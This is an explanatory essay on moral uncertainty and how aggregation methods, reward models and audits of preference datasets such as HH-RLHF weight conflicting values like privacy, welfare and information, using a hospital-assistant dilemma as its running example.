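# Aggregating moral judgements under uncertainty, and how the methods weight conflicting values in preference data

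## What moral uncertainty is and what preference data record

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable that would remain even for someone who knew all the relevant facts. Philosophers ask how a morally uncertain person should act. AI developers face a similar question when they train a model on the judgements of many people who disagree, because the model has to give one answer to whoever is asking. Both need an aggregation method, which is a rule that turns several moral verdicts into one ranking or choice. Philosophers call such a rule a "metanormative theory".

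### Uncertainty about facts and about morals

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) starts with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat out or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all this, but she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. She therefore doesn't know whether she has to give the money away, and more facts about nets or malaria would not help her.

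Someone deciding whether to pack waterproofs, by contrast, is unsure about the weather. She knows how much she dislikes getting wet and how much she dislikes carrying waterproofs, and by evening she will know whether it rained. The example comes from *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019).

The standard theory for choosing when we are uncertain about facts is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli illustrates this with an asteroid that has a 1-in-1000 chance of wiping out humanity and a million-dollar device that would deflect it. Obviously we should build the device, even though the money will almost certainly be wasted. Sepielli then asks whether the same reasoning applies to morals, so that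 a small chance that eating meat is gravely wrong could be reason enough to stop.

Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on her beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view "externalism". Brian Weatherson argues for it on the grounds that a good person cares about her friends or about suffering, whereas someone who bases her choices on how probable she finds different moral views cares about rightness in the abstract, which he regards as a kind of fetish. Elizabeth Harman argues that rejecting externalism would excuse people for terrible acts as long as they were ignorant of basic moral principles.

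MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds some plausibility in the view that it does. The risotto is better on one of these views and worse on neither, so it seems odd to say that nothing counts against the foie gras. The case is easy because Jane gives up nothing by choosing the risotto. But it suggests that a view someone mostly rejects can still affect what she should do, and every aggregation method except the crudest builds on that idea.

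The conflicts that matter for AI systems are harder than Jane's. Suppose a woman asks a hospital's AI assistant for her brother's diagnosis. Telling her would give her information she wants and perhaps needs, but it would also override his right to decide who learns about his illness. A third course, such as putting them in touch with each other, may be better for their welfare. Part of the difficulty is factual, since the assistant may not know whether he has agreed, whether he is in danger or whether she looks after him. But someone who knew all of this could still be unsure how much his right to privacy counts against what his sister stands to gain.

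Moral uncertainty in this sense exists within one person's mind, so it is different from disagreement between people. A nurse who leans 60 to 40 towards protecting the brother's privacy is uncertain. A hundred nurses could also split 60 to 40 without any of them being uncertain, if sixty were sure that he may keep his secret and forty were sure that his sister should know.

Moral disagreement and moral uncertainty are connected. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when equally intelligent and well-read people disagree about a moral issue, each should lose some confidence in her own view. They add that people are overconfident in general (those who call themselves 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time) and probably no less so in ethics. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare an uncertain person to a group whose members are in conflict but which can act only as a whole, and this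 lets them borrow tools from the theory of group choice.

Still, a degree of belief in a moral view should track how likely the view is to be true, so one good argument can justify changing it overnight. The number of people who hold that view is a fact about a population, and the usual reason to respect it is fairness to the people in it.

### Theories and their numbers

In the formal framework, a theory is anything that assesses the options. It can be a complete moral system, such as a form of utilitarianism on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. MacAskill and colleagues also allow single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die, so "Privacy counts for a great deal" can serve as a theory in the hospital example.

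A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1, and a person's credences in rival theories sum to 1. Philosophers differ on whether to use the credences people actually have or the ones they ought to have. Sepielli objects to relying on confidence alone, since it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he felt sure of his principles. MacAskill and colleagues leave the matter open and say their results hold either way.

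Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) represents a theory *t* as a function that assigns each available action *a* a real number *t(a)*, and the credence in that theory as *c(t)*. An aggregation method takes these numbers and returns a single ranking of the actions.

It is tempting to multiply each *t(a)* by *c(t)* and add. Whether that makes sense depends on how much the numbers mean, and not every theory supplies numbers that mean much. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish four cases:

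| Type of theory | What it settles | Changes to the numbers that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preorder | A ranking with gaps: some pairs of options have no order | None to make, since no set of numbers represents it |
| Ordinal scale | A complete ranking, without distances | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval scale | The ranking, and how large one difference is relative to another | Multiplying by a positive number *k* and adding a constant *c* |
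| Ratio scale | All of this, and a real zero | Multiplying by a positive number *k* |

Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is set by convention. Weight has a real zero, so one object can be twice as heavy as another. A theory with only an ordinal scale is like the finishing order of a race without the times. It ranks refusing the sister above telling her but doesn't specify how much better refusing is. A method that includes such a theory therefore has to work from rankings alone, much as an election does.

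Even when each theory has an interval scale, values still can't be meaningfully added across theories. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between two theories. Option A is 10 points better than option B on the first theory, and B is 6 points better than A on the second. Weighted by credence, A's lead is 5 points and B's is 3, so A wins. But an interval scale has no fixed unit, so the second theory's numbers can be doubled without changing the theory. B's lead on that theory is then 12 points, or 6 after weighting, and B wins. The result depends on the choice of units, and neither theory provides a basis for that choice.

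The sum requires what MacAskill and colleagues call unit-comparability, which means it must be meaningful to say that a difference on one theory is so many times as large as a difference on another. The theories do not need a shared zero, because adding 100 to every option on one theory raises all the totals by the same amount, so the same option still wins.

It is unclear where a shared unit for comparing moral theories could come from. As Sepielli points out, utilitarianism doesn't specify how large its differences in value are compared with those of a rival theory, which it implies is false. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a central problem in the field, and reports that Brian Hedden considers it insoluble and takes this as a reason to be an externalist. That conclusion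 seems premature, because some aggregation methods don't make such comparisons, though they have other drawbacks.

### From theology to machine ethics

Catholic theologians argued about moral uncertainty long before it was a named field. MacAskill and colleagues list Bartolomé de Medina (1577), Blaise Pascal (1657) and Alphonsus Liguori (1755). In the seventeenth century, the Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and some accepted an act if the principle allowing it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

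The modern debate took off with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000. Jacob Ross followed with an article in the journal *Ethics* in 2006, and his publication list at the University of Southern California includes new papers on the subject from 2025 and 2026. In 2009 Sepielli proposed comparing theories through rankings that they share. William MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis and a 2016 article treated part of the problem as a voting problem. In 2020 MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord brought the work together in a book, which they could still describe as only the second modern one on the topic.

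In 2017, Kyle Bogosian applied the idea to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act morally. According to Szabo and colleagues, the common approach had been to implement a single ethical theory, which is awkward when people disagree about which theory to use. Bogosian proposed building the uncertainty into the machine instead, and others took up the proposal.

Philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of belief in a theory, but in some work on AI the meaning has shifted towards the proportion of people who endorse it. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) sorts the moral differences within a society into a small number of classes with distinct moral preferences, and uses these classes to represent an AI system's moral uncertainty. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) collect people's judgements about morally difficult scenarios, infer from these what each person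 values, and then combine the results into one objective for the machine. They treat a credence mainly as the proportion of people who endorse a theory, although they allow that it can also express one individual's confidence. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but an argument for a method that assumes credences are probabilities that a theory is true does not automatically apply when they are proportions of supporters.

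### How developers make and use preference data

Companies that train language models mostly skip the theories and collect judgements directly. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between its answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model to favour answers that the reward model scores highly.

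The preference dataset comes from the second step. In the simplest case, an annotator sees a request and two answers to it, and marks the better one. This only compares the two answers, and both may be wrong. Many interfaces let annotators mark how much better an answer is, on a scale of five levels from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or of eight levels, which rules out ties. Annotators can also rank more than two answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked between four and nine, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs. Increasingly, the judge is another language model, which costs far less than a person. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgements used for the latest systems.

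Whatever interface annotators use, developers usually reduce each judgement to a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, which discards how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen one. Meta kept this information when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a larger gap in reward between the two answers where annotators had reported a stronger preference. It dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

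The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra component that turns a request and an answer into a single number, the reward *r*. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function, written σ, of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

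Two answers with equal rewards are each chosen with a probability of one half. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward answer to about 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected answer), which is close to zero when the chosen answer's reward is far higher and grows roughly in line with the gap when it is far lower. Because the penalty depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

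The reward scale does have a unit, but it is easy to misread. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators prefer a neatly formatted answer to a messy one with the same content, while 60 of 100 prefer refusing to tell the sister the diagnosis over telling her. A reward model that matched these figures exactly would put the formatting gap at about 2.9 and the privacy gap at about 0.4, even if no one involved believed that formatting matters seven times as much as privacy. The gaps measure how consistently annotators prefer the same answer, whereas choiceworthiness is supposed to measure how much is at stake.

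The data also don't record why annotators chose an answer or how sure they were. One annotator picks the refusal because the brother has a right to privacy, another because she worries that the assistant has the diagnosis wrong, which is a factual doubt, and a third because he likes its tone. One of them may have found the case obvious, and another may have nearly chosen the other answer. All three choices produce the same entry, which contains the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In Lambert's view, even a good model of preferences compresses something with many dimensions into a single number.

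He lists as open questions whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as signal. The standard reward model cannot distinguish these possibilities. The gap in reward comes out near zero whether a hundred annotators are all undecided about the sister's request and choose more or less at random, or fifty are certain that the assistant must refuse and fifty are certain that it must tell her.

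## Different things called a weight

Every method for combining moral judgements uses weights, but the word "weight" refers to at least five different quantities. All five are easy to write as numbers between 0 and 1, so the arithmetic still works when someone substitutes one for another. The case of the hospital assistant deciding whether to tell a woman her brother's diagnosis shows how they differ.

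| Quantity | In the hospital example | What would make it correct | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in a theory | How likely it is that patients have an absolute right to secrecy | It fits the strength of the case for the theory | Arguments, counterexamples, the views of well-informed people |
| Importance of a value (its trade-off weight) | How much privacy counts against information, if both count | It matches the rate at which one value really makes up for the other | Considered judgements about cases where the two conflict |
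| Stakes | How much worse telling is than refusing, on one theory | It follows from the theory and the facts of the case | The content of the theory, and facts such as how serious the illness is |
| Frequency of a value in data (its coverage) | The share of training examples that concern privacy | The count is accurate | Counting examples |
| Reliability of a judge | How often an annotator or a model gets such cases right | It matches the judge's real rate of error | A track record on cases with known answers |

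A theory's stakes change from one choice to the next. If a theory holds that privacy matters enormously, it has almost nothing at stake when the sister only asks about visiting hours, but it can decide the outcome even at a tiny credence when its stakes are huge. Coverage is the only one of the five kinds of weight that anyone can settle by counting. It isn't obvious what a credence of, say, 0.6 should mean, and Sepielli lists assigning intermediate probabilities to moral propositions among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

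Suppose that telling the sister would give her 5 points of useful information and take 3 points of privacy from her brother, and that a point of privacy counts three times as much as a point of information. Refusing then scores 9 and telling scores 5, so refusing is better. Now suppose someone instead weights each value by its share of the training examples, and that 90% of them concern information and 10% concern privacy. Telling now scores 4.5 and refusing scores 0.3, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

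Credence and importance are also easy to confuse. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the people a machine serves may believe some moral theories more than others. The paper represents this by ranking the theories, so that any gain on a higher-ranked theory takes priority over any gain on a lower-ranked one. If people thought a theory about privacy was slightly more likely to be true than one about information, the machine would withhold any amount of information to prevent the smallest loss of privacy, as if they thought privacy was infinitely more important.

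Szabo and Modgil deliberately include reliability in credence. In their example, a firefighting robot in a country under blockade can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, gives the insulin 1 and the patient 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates where it doesn't, gives the insulin 4 and the patient 3. With credences of 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second, the insulin scores 2.2 and the patient 1.2. But the robot is bad at forecasting, so Szabo and Modgil cut the credence behind any verdict that needs a forecast to a tenth, separately for each action, and then rescale the credences to sum to 1. Both verdicts on the insulin need forecasts, so rescaling returns those credences to 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule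 about saving lives and needs no forecast, so its credence rises to about 0.87. The patient now scores 2.61, and the robot saves the patient even though both theories rank the insulin higher.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, and argue that the result isn't necessarily a problem. It occurs because the two rooms get their scores from different mixtures of theories.

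An uncertain forecast is a reason to doubt the score of 4 that two-level utilitarianism gives the insulin, since the blockade may end soon. But it doesn't justify trusting that theory more about one room than about the other. If the doubt instead lowered the insulin's score under each theory, the robot would change its choice only if at least one theory changed its recommendation.

### Rival theories or values that all count

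Credences in rival theories sum to 1, so anyone who becomes surer of one theory has to become less sure of the others. Welfare, rights and information can therefore have credences only if they are rival claims, at most one of which can be true.

On an absolutist view of rights, the hospital may never disclose a diagnosis without consent. On a utilitarian view, privacy matters only because breaches of it leave people worse off. These views can't both be right, so someone torn between them needs credences, which express how likely each is to be right. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives each theory one value to maximise, which is convenient, although its formalism allows several. But "information matters" then becomes a theory on which nothing else matters, and hardly anyone believes that. A person who gives it a credence of 0.3 has probably recorded how important they think information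 is, rather than how likely they think the theory is to be right.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that several basic moral considerations are valid at once, and he called them prima facie duties. Each is a feature of an act that would settle what we ought to do if nothing else counted. His provisional list covers keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. If someone has promised to meet a friend but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, they should prevent the accident. The promise still counts, so they would feel compunction about breaking it and would owe the friend something to make up for it.

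The two readings differ in what the brother is owed. If an assistant tells the sister because the privacy theory is probably false, it has probably done him no wrong. But telling her because her need outweighs his privacy overrides a real claim, and someone should at least let him know.

Ross's main argument against a single duty to do the most good is a case in which keeping a promise would give one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would give someone else 1,001. Few people think we should break it. Utilitarians reply that broken promises damage trust, so keeping the promise does more good overall. Ross answers that we can always raise the second figure until breaking the promise does slightly more good despite that damage. He adds that a promise between two men dying alone would still be binding, although breaking it could not affect anyone's trust in promises. The dispute matters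 for labelling data by value. If privacy matters only because patients who trust hospitals seek treatment, then scoring an answer on both privacy and welfare counts the same benefit twice.

Ross thought that not harming people is generally more binding than helping them, and that it takes a large gain in general good to justify breaking a promise, but he saw no general rules for weighing duties against each other. The philosopher David McNaughton doubted that Ross could coherently call some duties more binding than others. *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?* (2010) defends Ross's claim. John Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, called this kind of view "half a conception" because it has no criteria for weighing its principles. Ross's answer to this objection was that his opponents have the same gap, since anyone who thinks that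 knowledge and pleasure are both good has to judge without a formula which is the greater good in a given case.

He was certain that promises count, but he thought that we are never certain what to do when duties conflict. The remaining uncertainty on his view is about the trade-off weights, and credences can apply to those. Suppose designers think a point of privacy is equally likely to be worth three points of information or half a point. If they fix the value of information at 1, privacy is worth 1.75 on average, and refusing the sister wins by 5.25 to 5. If they keep the same hypotheses and credences but fix the value of privacy at 1 instead, information is worth a third or 2, which averages about 1.17, and the decision flips to telling her, by about 5.8 to 3.

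Jennifer Carr's 2020 article "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" seems to offer a way around such problems. She proposes that people assign credences directly to hypotheses about how valuable their options are, without asking which theory each hypothesis comes from. They can then choose the option with the highest expected value. This suits people who have never held a theory and works equally well whether values are rivals or all count.

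In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) agrees that this works once all the hypotheses share a unit of value, but points out that dropping the theories doesn't supply that unit. He imagines someone unsure whether to eat fish who finds two functions to maximise, one on Peter Singer's blog and one in an old manuscript by Ross. That person has no way to tell how many of Singer's units equal one of Ross's.

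Aboodi thinks a person whose own intuitions conflict can find a fixed unit for comparing them. If animal suffering is negligible, his character Inti scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, eating scores −6. Avoiding stays at −1, the fixed unit, because her disappointment at missing lunch is equally bad either way. With equal credences, eating averages −2.5, so she should leave the fish. Similarly, designers who are unsure only about privacy have a reason to hold the value of information fixed. But Aboodi thinks the problem of finding a fixed unit typically remains when the uncertainty comes from trusting experts or from disagreement with peers. Developers who learn about values from thousands of annotators are much closer to that position than to Inti's.

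Ross's reading seems the better default for labels such as welfare, rights and information, since most people think all three count. Credences are still useful for the trade-off weights between the three, and for theories in which one of them doesn't count.

### From population shares to credences

Much work on AI takes credences from public opinion. Szabo and colleagues define a credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Szabo and Modgil assign two theories credences of 0.5 each when a population splits evenly between them, without arguing for this step. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) define credence as the degree of belief that an agent or its designer has in a theory, but they allow the designer to set it by surveying stakeholders. They later describe it as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours the theory.

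To get from "60% of people hold theory T" to "T has a 0.6 chance of being true", we'd need to assume that each person holds one theory, that the survey identified it correctly, and that people's opinions are evidence of the truth to exactly the right degree. Suppose 100 people judge independently between T and its only rival, each with a 60% chance of being right, and 60 of them choose T. If we start from even odds, each vote for T multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 and each vote against divides them by 1.5, so the surplus of 20 votes gives odds of over 3,000 to 1. If each person is right only half the time, the credence stays at 0.5. If people tend to be wrong, the majority is evidence against T. A share of 60% is therefore compatible with almost any credence, depending on how reliable and how independent the judges are.

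So popularity by itself is not evidence of truth. Ross gave opinion a larger role than most philosophers do, and called the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people "the data of ethics". But he wanted theorists to compare those convictions and reject the ones that fail on reflection, which is very different from counting how many people hold each one.

A better argument for using population shares is that they are fair. If a decision belongs to a group and its members have equal claims to influence it, then it is reasonable to give a view held by 60% of them 60% of the say, whether or not the view is true. Ecoffet and Lehman call a principle of this kind "proportional say", and Szabo and colleagues appeal to democracy and public trust. One objection is that some decisions don't belong to the group. The brother's right to privacy is supposed to protect him even if 60% of the public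 would be willing to read his medical records. It also matters whom the developers survey, since patients and their relatives may well answer differently.

Treating a weight as a probability leads to different behaviour from treating it as a share of the public. A 1% chance that an act is monstrous may be reason enough to avoid it, just as a small chance of an asteroid strike justifies building a deflector. Szabo and colleagues object to letting a theory with 1% support decide what a machine does, because the machine would then ignore nearly everyone it serves. Their objection is strong if the 1% is a share of the public, but much weaker if it is the probability that the theory is correct.

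### Weighting judges by their reliability

When judges disagree, it seems sensible to give more weight to the better ones. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. They had several models score the narrator's behaviour in 42,501 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable), under each of five moral theories.

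Their method assumes that each case has a hidden label, acceptable or not. For every model *m*, it estimates the typical score and the spread of scores for acceptable cases, and does the same for unacceptable ones. These estimates show how probable the model's actual score *a* would be under either label. If both labels start out equally likely, the probability γ that a case is acceptable is

$$\gamma = \frac{\prod_m f_m(a_m \mid \text{acceptable})}{\prod_m f_m(a_m \mid \text{acceptable}) + \prod_m f_m(a_m \mid \text{unacceptable})}$$

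The method then uses these probabilities to re-estimate each model's typical scores and spreads, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilise. A model has more influence if its scores for acceptable and unacceptable cases are far apart and vary little within each kind. In a group of four models, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.66 on acceptable cases and 0.42 on unacceptable ones, while Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40 and so had less influence.

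Yuan and colleagues then retrained the outlier, Llama, by adjusting its internal representations of the words "deontology" (the view that morality consists of rules and duties) and "utilitarianism" to bring its answers closer to the consensus. Its agreement with the group, on a scale up to 100, rose from 38 to 59 for deontology and from 42 to 50 for utilitarianism. When the group consisted of four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, retraining the weakest one made its agreement worse.

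A test of the weighting added a fake judge that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, the fake judge agreed with the group verdict more closely than any real model did, because its extreme scores moved the average more than the real models' moderate ones. Under the reliability method, the fake judge had almost no effect on how well the real models agreed with the group verdict.

That result is useful, but a random judge is very different from a dissenter who is right. Suppose most of the models rate telling a patient's relatives the diagnosis as acceptable, and one model correctly rates it as wrong. The majority will usually outweigh the dissenter, and the method will label those cases acceptable. The dissenter's low scores then look like errors and reduce its estimated reliability. If it disagreed with the others about nearly everything, the formula would even treat its approval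 as evidence that an act is wrong. If it dissented only about privacy, it would keep most of its influence but still tend to be outweighed on privacy, because the method estimates one set of figures per model for all topics. Retraining could then remove the disagreement.

Yuan and colleagues say they aim for "coherence over correctness", since such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. They distinguish plausible alternative views from poor performance, but they identify poor performance by low agreement with the consensus, which could come from a confused model or a perceptive one. The reliability they measure is therefore closer to conformity. Testing reliability would require cases whose answers people had settled independently of the models' consensus, including some that most of the models get wrong.

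Their comparison with human judgements suggests that such cases exist. Across 400 dilemmas, the models' consensus matched people's verdicts 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, where chance would give 50%. On the cases that people found clearest, it matched 68% and 78% of the time. In one dilemma, a man bought his nephews a games console, then traded it for furniture when they neglected school because of it. The Asian and European annotator groups both found this acceptable under both theories, but the models' consensus was that it was immoral. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the consensus can offer a valuable alternative perspective in such cases. But a single model that disagreed with the other models as often as their consensus disagreed with people would be a candidate for retraining.

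## What audits of preference datasets have found

An audit of the values covered in three widely used datasets found that justice and rights hardly appear. The weight that models trained on these datasets will give to rights depends on which answers annotators chose when rights were at stake, and counting topics doesn't reveal those choices.

### Seven categories and three datasets

To build the value categories in *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine academic journals, mostly in philosophy, for "human value". They kept 120 of the 2,361 articles they collected, assigned each article the value it mainly discussed, and grouped these values into seven categories. Five researchers at an American university then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. Each entry in the dataset is a conversation with an AI assistant, with one final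 answer marked as chosen and another as rejected.

The five researchers gave each text a single label for its dominant value. To check that they were using the labels the same way, all five first labelled the same 200 texts independently. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels to sort texts into the same categories, using RoBERTa, a small language model, as its base. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, and when people checked 500 of its labels, they accepted 84%. The table gives its F1 score for each category. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

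| Category | Share of hand-labelled texts | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | 0.813 |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | 0.649 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | 0.883 |

Finally, they ran the classifier on all of HH-RLHF and on two other datasets. WebGPT Comparisons comes from an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, and Alpaca GPT-4 consists of instructions with answers written by GPT-4.

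| Dataset | Texts | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen | 169,352 | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 169,352 | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 52,002 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 19,578 | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that all three datasets favour the usefulness of information over social and civic values. They worry most about models used in medicine or law enforcement, where ethical reasoning matters a lot.

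### What "skewed" means here

Obi and colleagues analysed three datasets, two of them without using any preference data. For WebGPT, they labelled only the first of the two answers to each question, whether or not annotators preferred it. Alpaca had only one answer per instruction. The results for these two datasets describe what people asked about and how a model replied.

In HH-RLHF, rights make up 1.76% of both the chosen and the rejected texts. This match is close to inevitable, because the two texts in a pair are the same conversation up to the final answer, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, or roughly a hundred words. If it cut off the end of longer texts, as is usual, it read identical words for both texts in many pairs.

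A label gives the topic of a text but not which side the answer takes, so better labels wouldn't solve the problem. One user in HH-RLHF asks why he shouldn't hit his dog, since he owns it. The exchange counts towards justice and rights, and it would still count if the annotator had preferred an answer that agreed with him. Obi and colleagues report a real case in which a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen answer suggested changing the definition of a woman. They classified the example under civility and tolerance, so it raises the coverage of tolerance even though training on it would push a model away from tolerance.

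Low coverage makes a trade-off weight uncertain, but it doesn't make the weight small. Suppose 20 comparisons in a dataset set privacy against information, and annotators side with privacy in 15 of them. A simple Bradley–Terry model with one number for each value would put privacy 1.1 points ahead, since a gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. If privacy won 1,500 of 2,000 such comparisons, the gap would still be 1.1, but the estimate would be more precise. With 20 comparisons, the data are compatible with privacy winning anywhere from about 52% to 89% of the time, and with 2,000 the range shrinks to between 73% and 77%.

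A real reward model also carries associations from its earlier training as a language model. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models favoured words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words related to communion, meaning connection with other people. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it persisted when the experiments varied the source and amount of data. Where a dataset contains little information about a value, the base model probably has more influence on the outcome.

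It is also unclear what share of the dataset should concern rights. Hardly anyone thinks that one request in seven to an AI assistant should concern justice, as equal shares of about 14% for the seven categories would imply. People mostly ask assistants for information. The 1.76% share of 169,352 pairs is nearly 3,000 comparisons, which may be plenty if they are varied but far too few if most are about insults or hitting pets. Obi and colleagues accept that an imbalance in numbers need not make a model perform badly, and say that the variety and quality of the examples also matter, but their audit doesn't measure variety within a category.

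### Boundaries, errors and age

The shares also depend on how the categories are defined. Asking where to get a flu vaccination counts under information seeking, but asking for the fastest way to lose ten pounds counts under well-being, even though both are requests for practical health information. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts under wisdom and knowledge because it isn't urgent. Because each text gets only one label, values that usually accompany a request for information tend to go uncounted.

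The written definitions put privacy under duty and accountability, together with confidentiality, but the discussion of the results lists it among the human rights that belong to justice. If a dataset contained the sister's request for her brother's diagnosis, a labeller could justify putting it in either category or under information seeking. This ambiguity matters for the headline result, because a single category combining duty and rights would have a hand-labelled share of 12.64%, four times the share for rights alone.

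The classifier adds errors of its own. Obi and colleagues attribute its weak scores for empathy and well-being to a shortage of examples, but justice had the fewest examples and the highest score. It's more likely that empathy and well-being scored poorly because they overlap more with the other categories. The score for justice is also uncertain, because the test set was a fifth of the hand-labelled texts and would have included only about 40 about justice. The classifier assigned 1.76% of the full dataset to justice, compared with 3.12% of the hand-labelled sample. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in a random sample of 6,501, so either the sample wasn't really random or the classifier misses many texts about justice. In WebGPT, the share was 0.04%, or about eight texts, so a handful of mistakes could halve or double it.

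The datasets are also old. WebGPT dates from 2021, HH-RLHF from 2022 and Alpaca GPT-4 from 2023. Companies do not publish most of the preference data behind their current models.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) labelled 334,610 pairs from six public datasets, including HH-RLHF and two whose papers appeared in 2026, Community Alignment and WildFeedback. They used 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. For each pair and each value, a language model judged which answer followed the value better, or whether neither did. A pair could count for several values, and about 82% counted for at least one.

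Liu and colleagues wanted 4,000 pairs for each value without using any pair twice. They managed this for 49 of the 66 values and dropped the other 17, attributing the shortfall to insufficient representation in public data. So gaps in coverage persist in newer datasets. But many of the 66 values concern an assistant's manners, such as avoiding padding or not sounding preachy, so the result is weak evidence about coverage of rights or welfare in particular. A value could also fall short because it shared pairs with other values, not only because it was rare.

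They then trained four open language models on one value at a time and tested how each model's behaviour changed on all 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the models' internal activations when they applied the values predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.45. An audit that groups values by their descriptions could therefore miss how training on one value affects another. For example, data about honesty or caution might strengthen or weaken a model's respect for privacy, and the share of examples that mention privacy would not reveal it.

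*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses open-ended answers in PRISM, a dataset of feedback on AI models from people in many countries. It finds that people who agree that truthfulness matters define it in different and conflicting ways. A single label for truthfulness would combine these definitions, even where they would favour different answers.

### Measuring which value wins

To estimate a trade-off weight, an audit has to link values to the answers that annotators or reward models prefer. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this by regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each text in 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF showed each of 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 were features a model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. They then fitted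 the scores of a reward model to the features:

$$r = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau x_\tau + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The term α accounts for whatever the two texts in pair *i* have in common, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the feature's "imprint", which is how much higher the reward is for a text with the feature than for one without it when their other features are the same.

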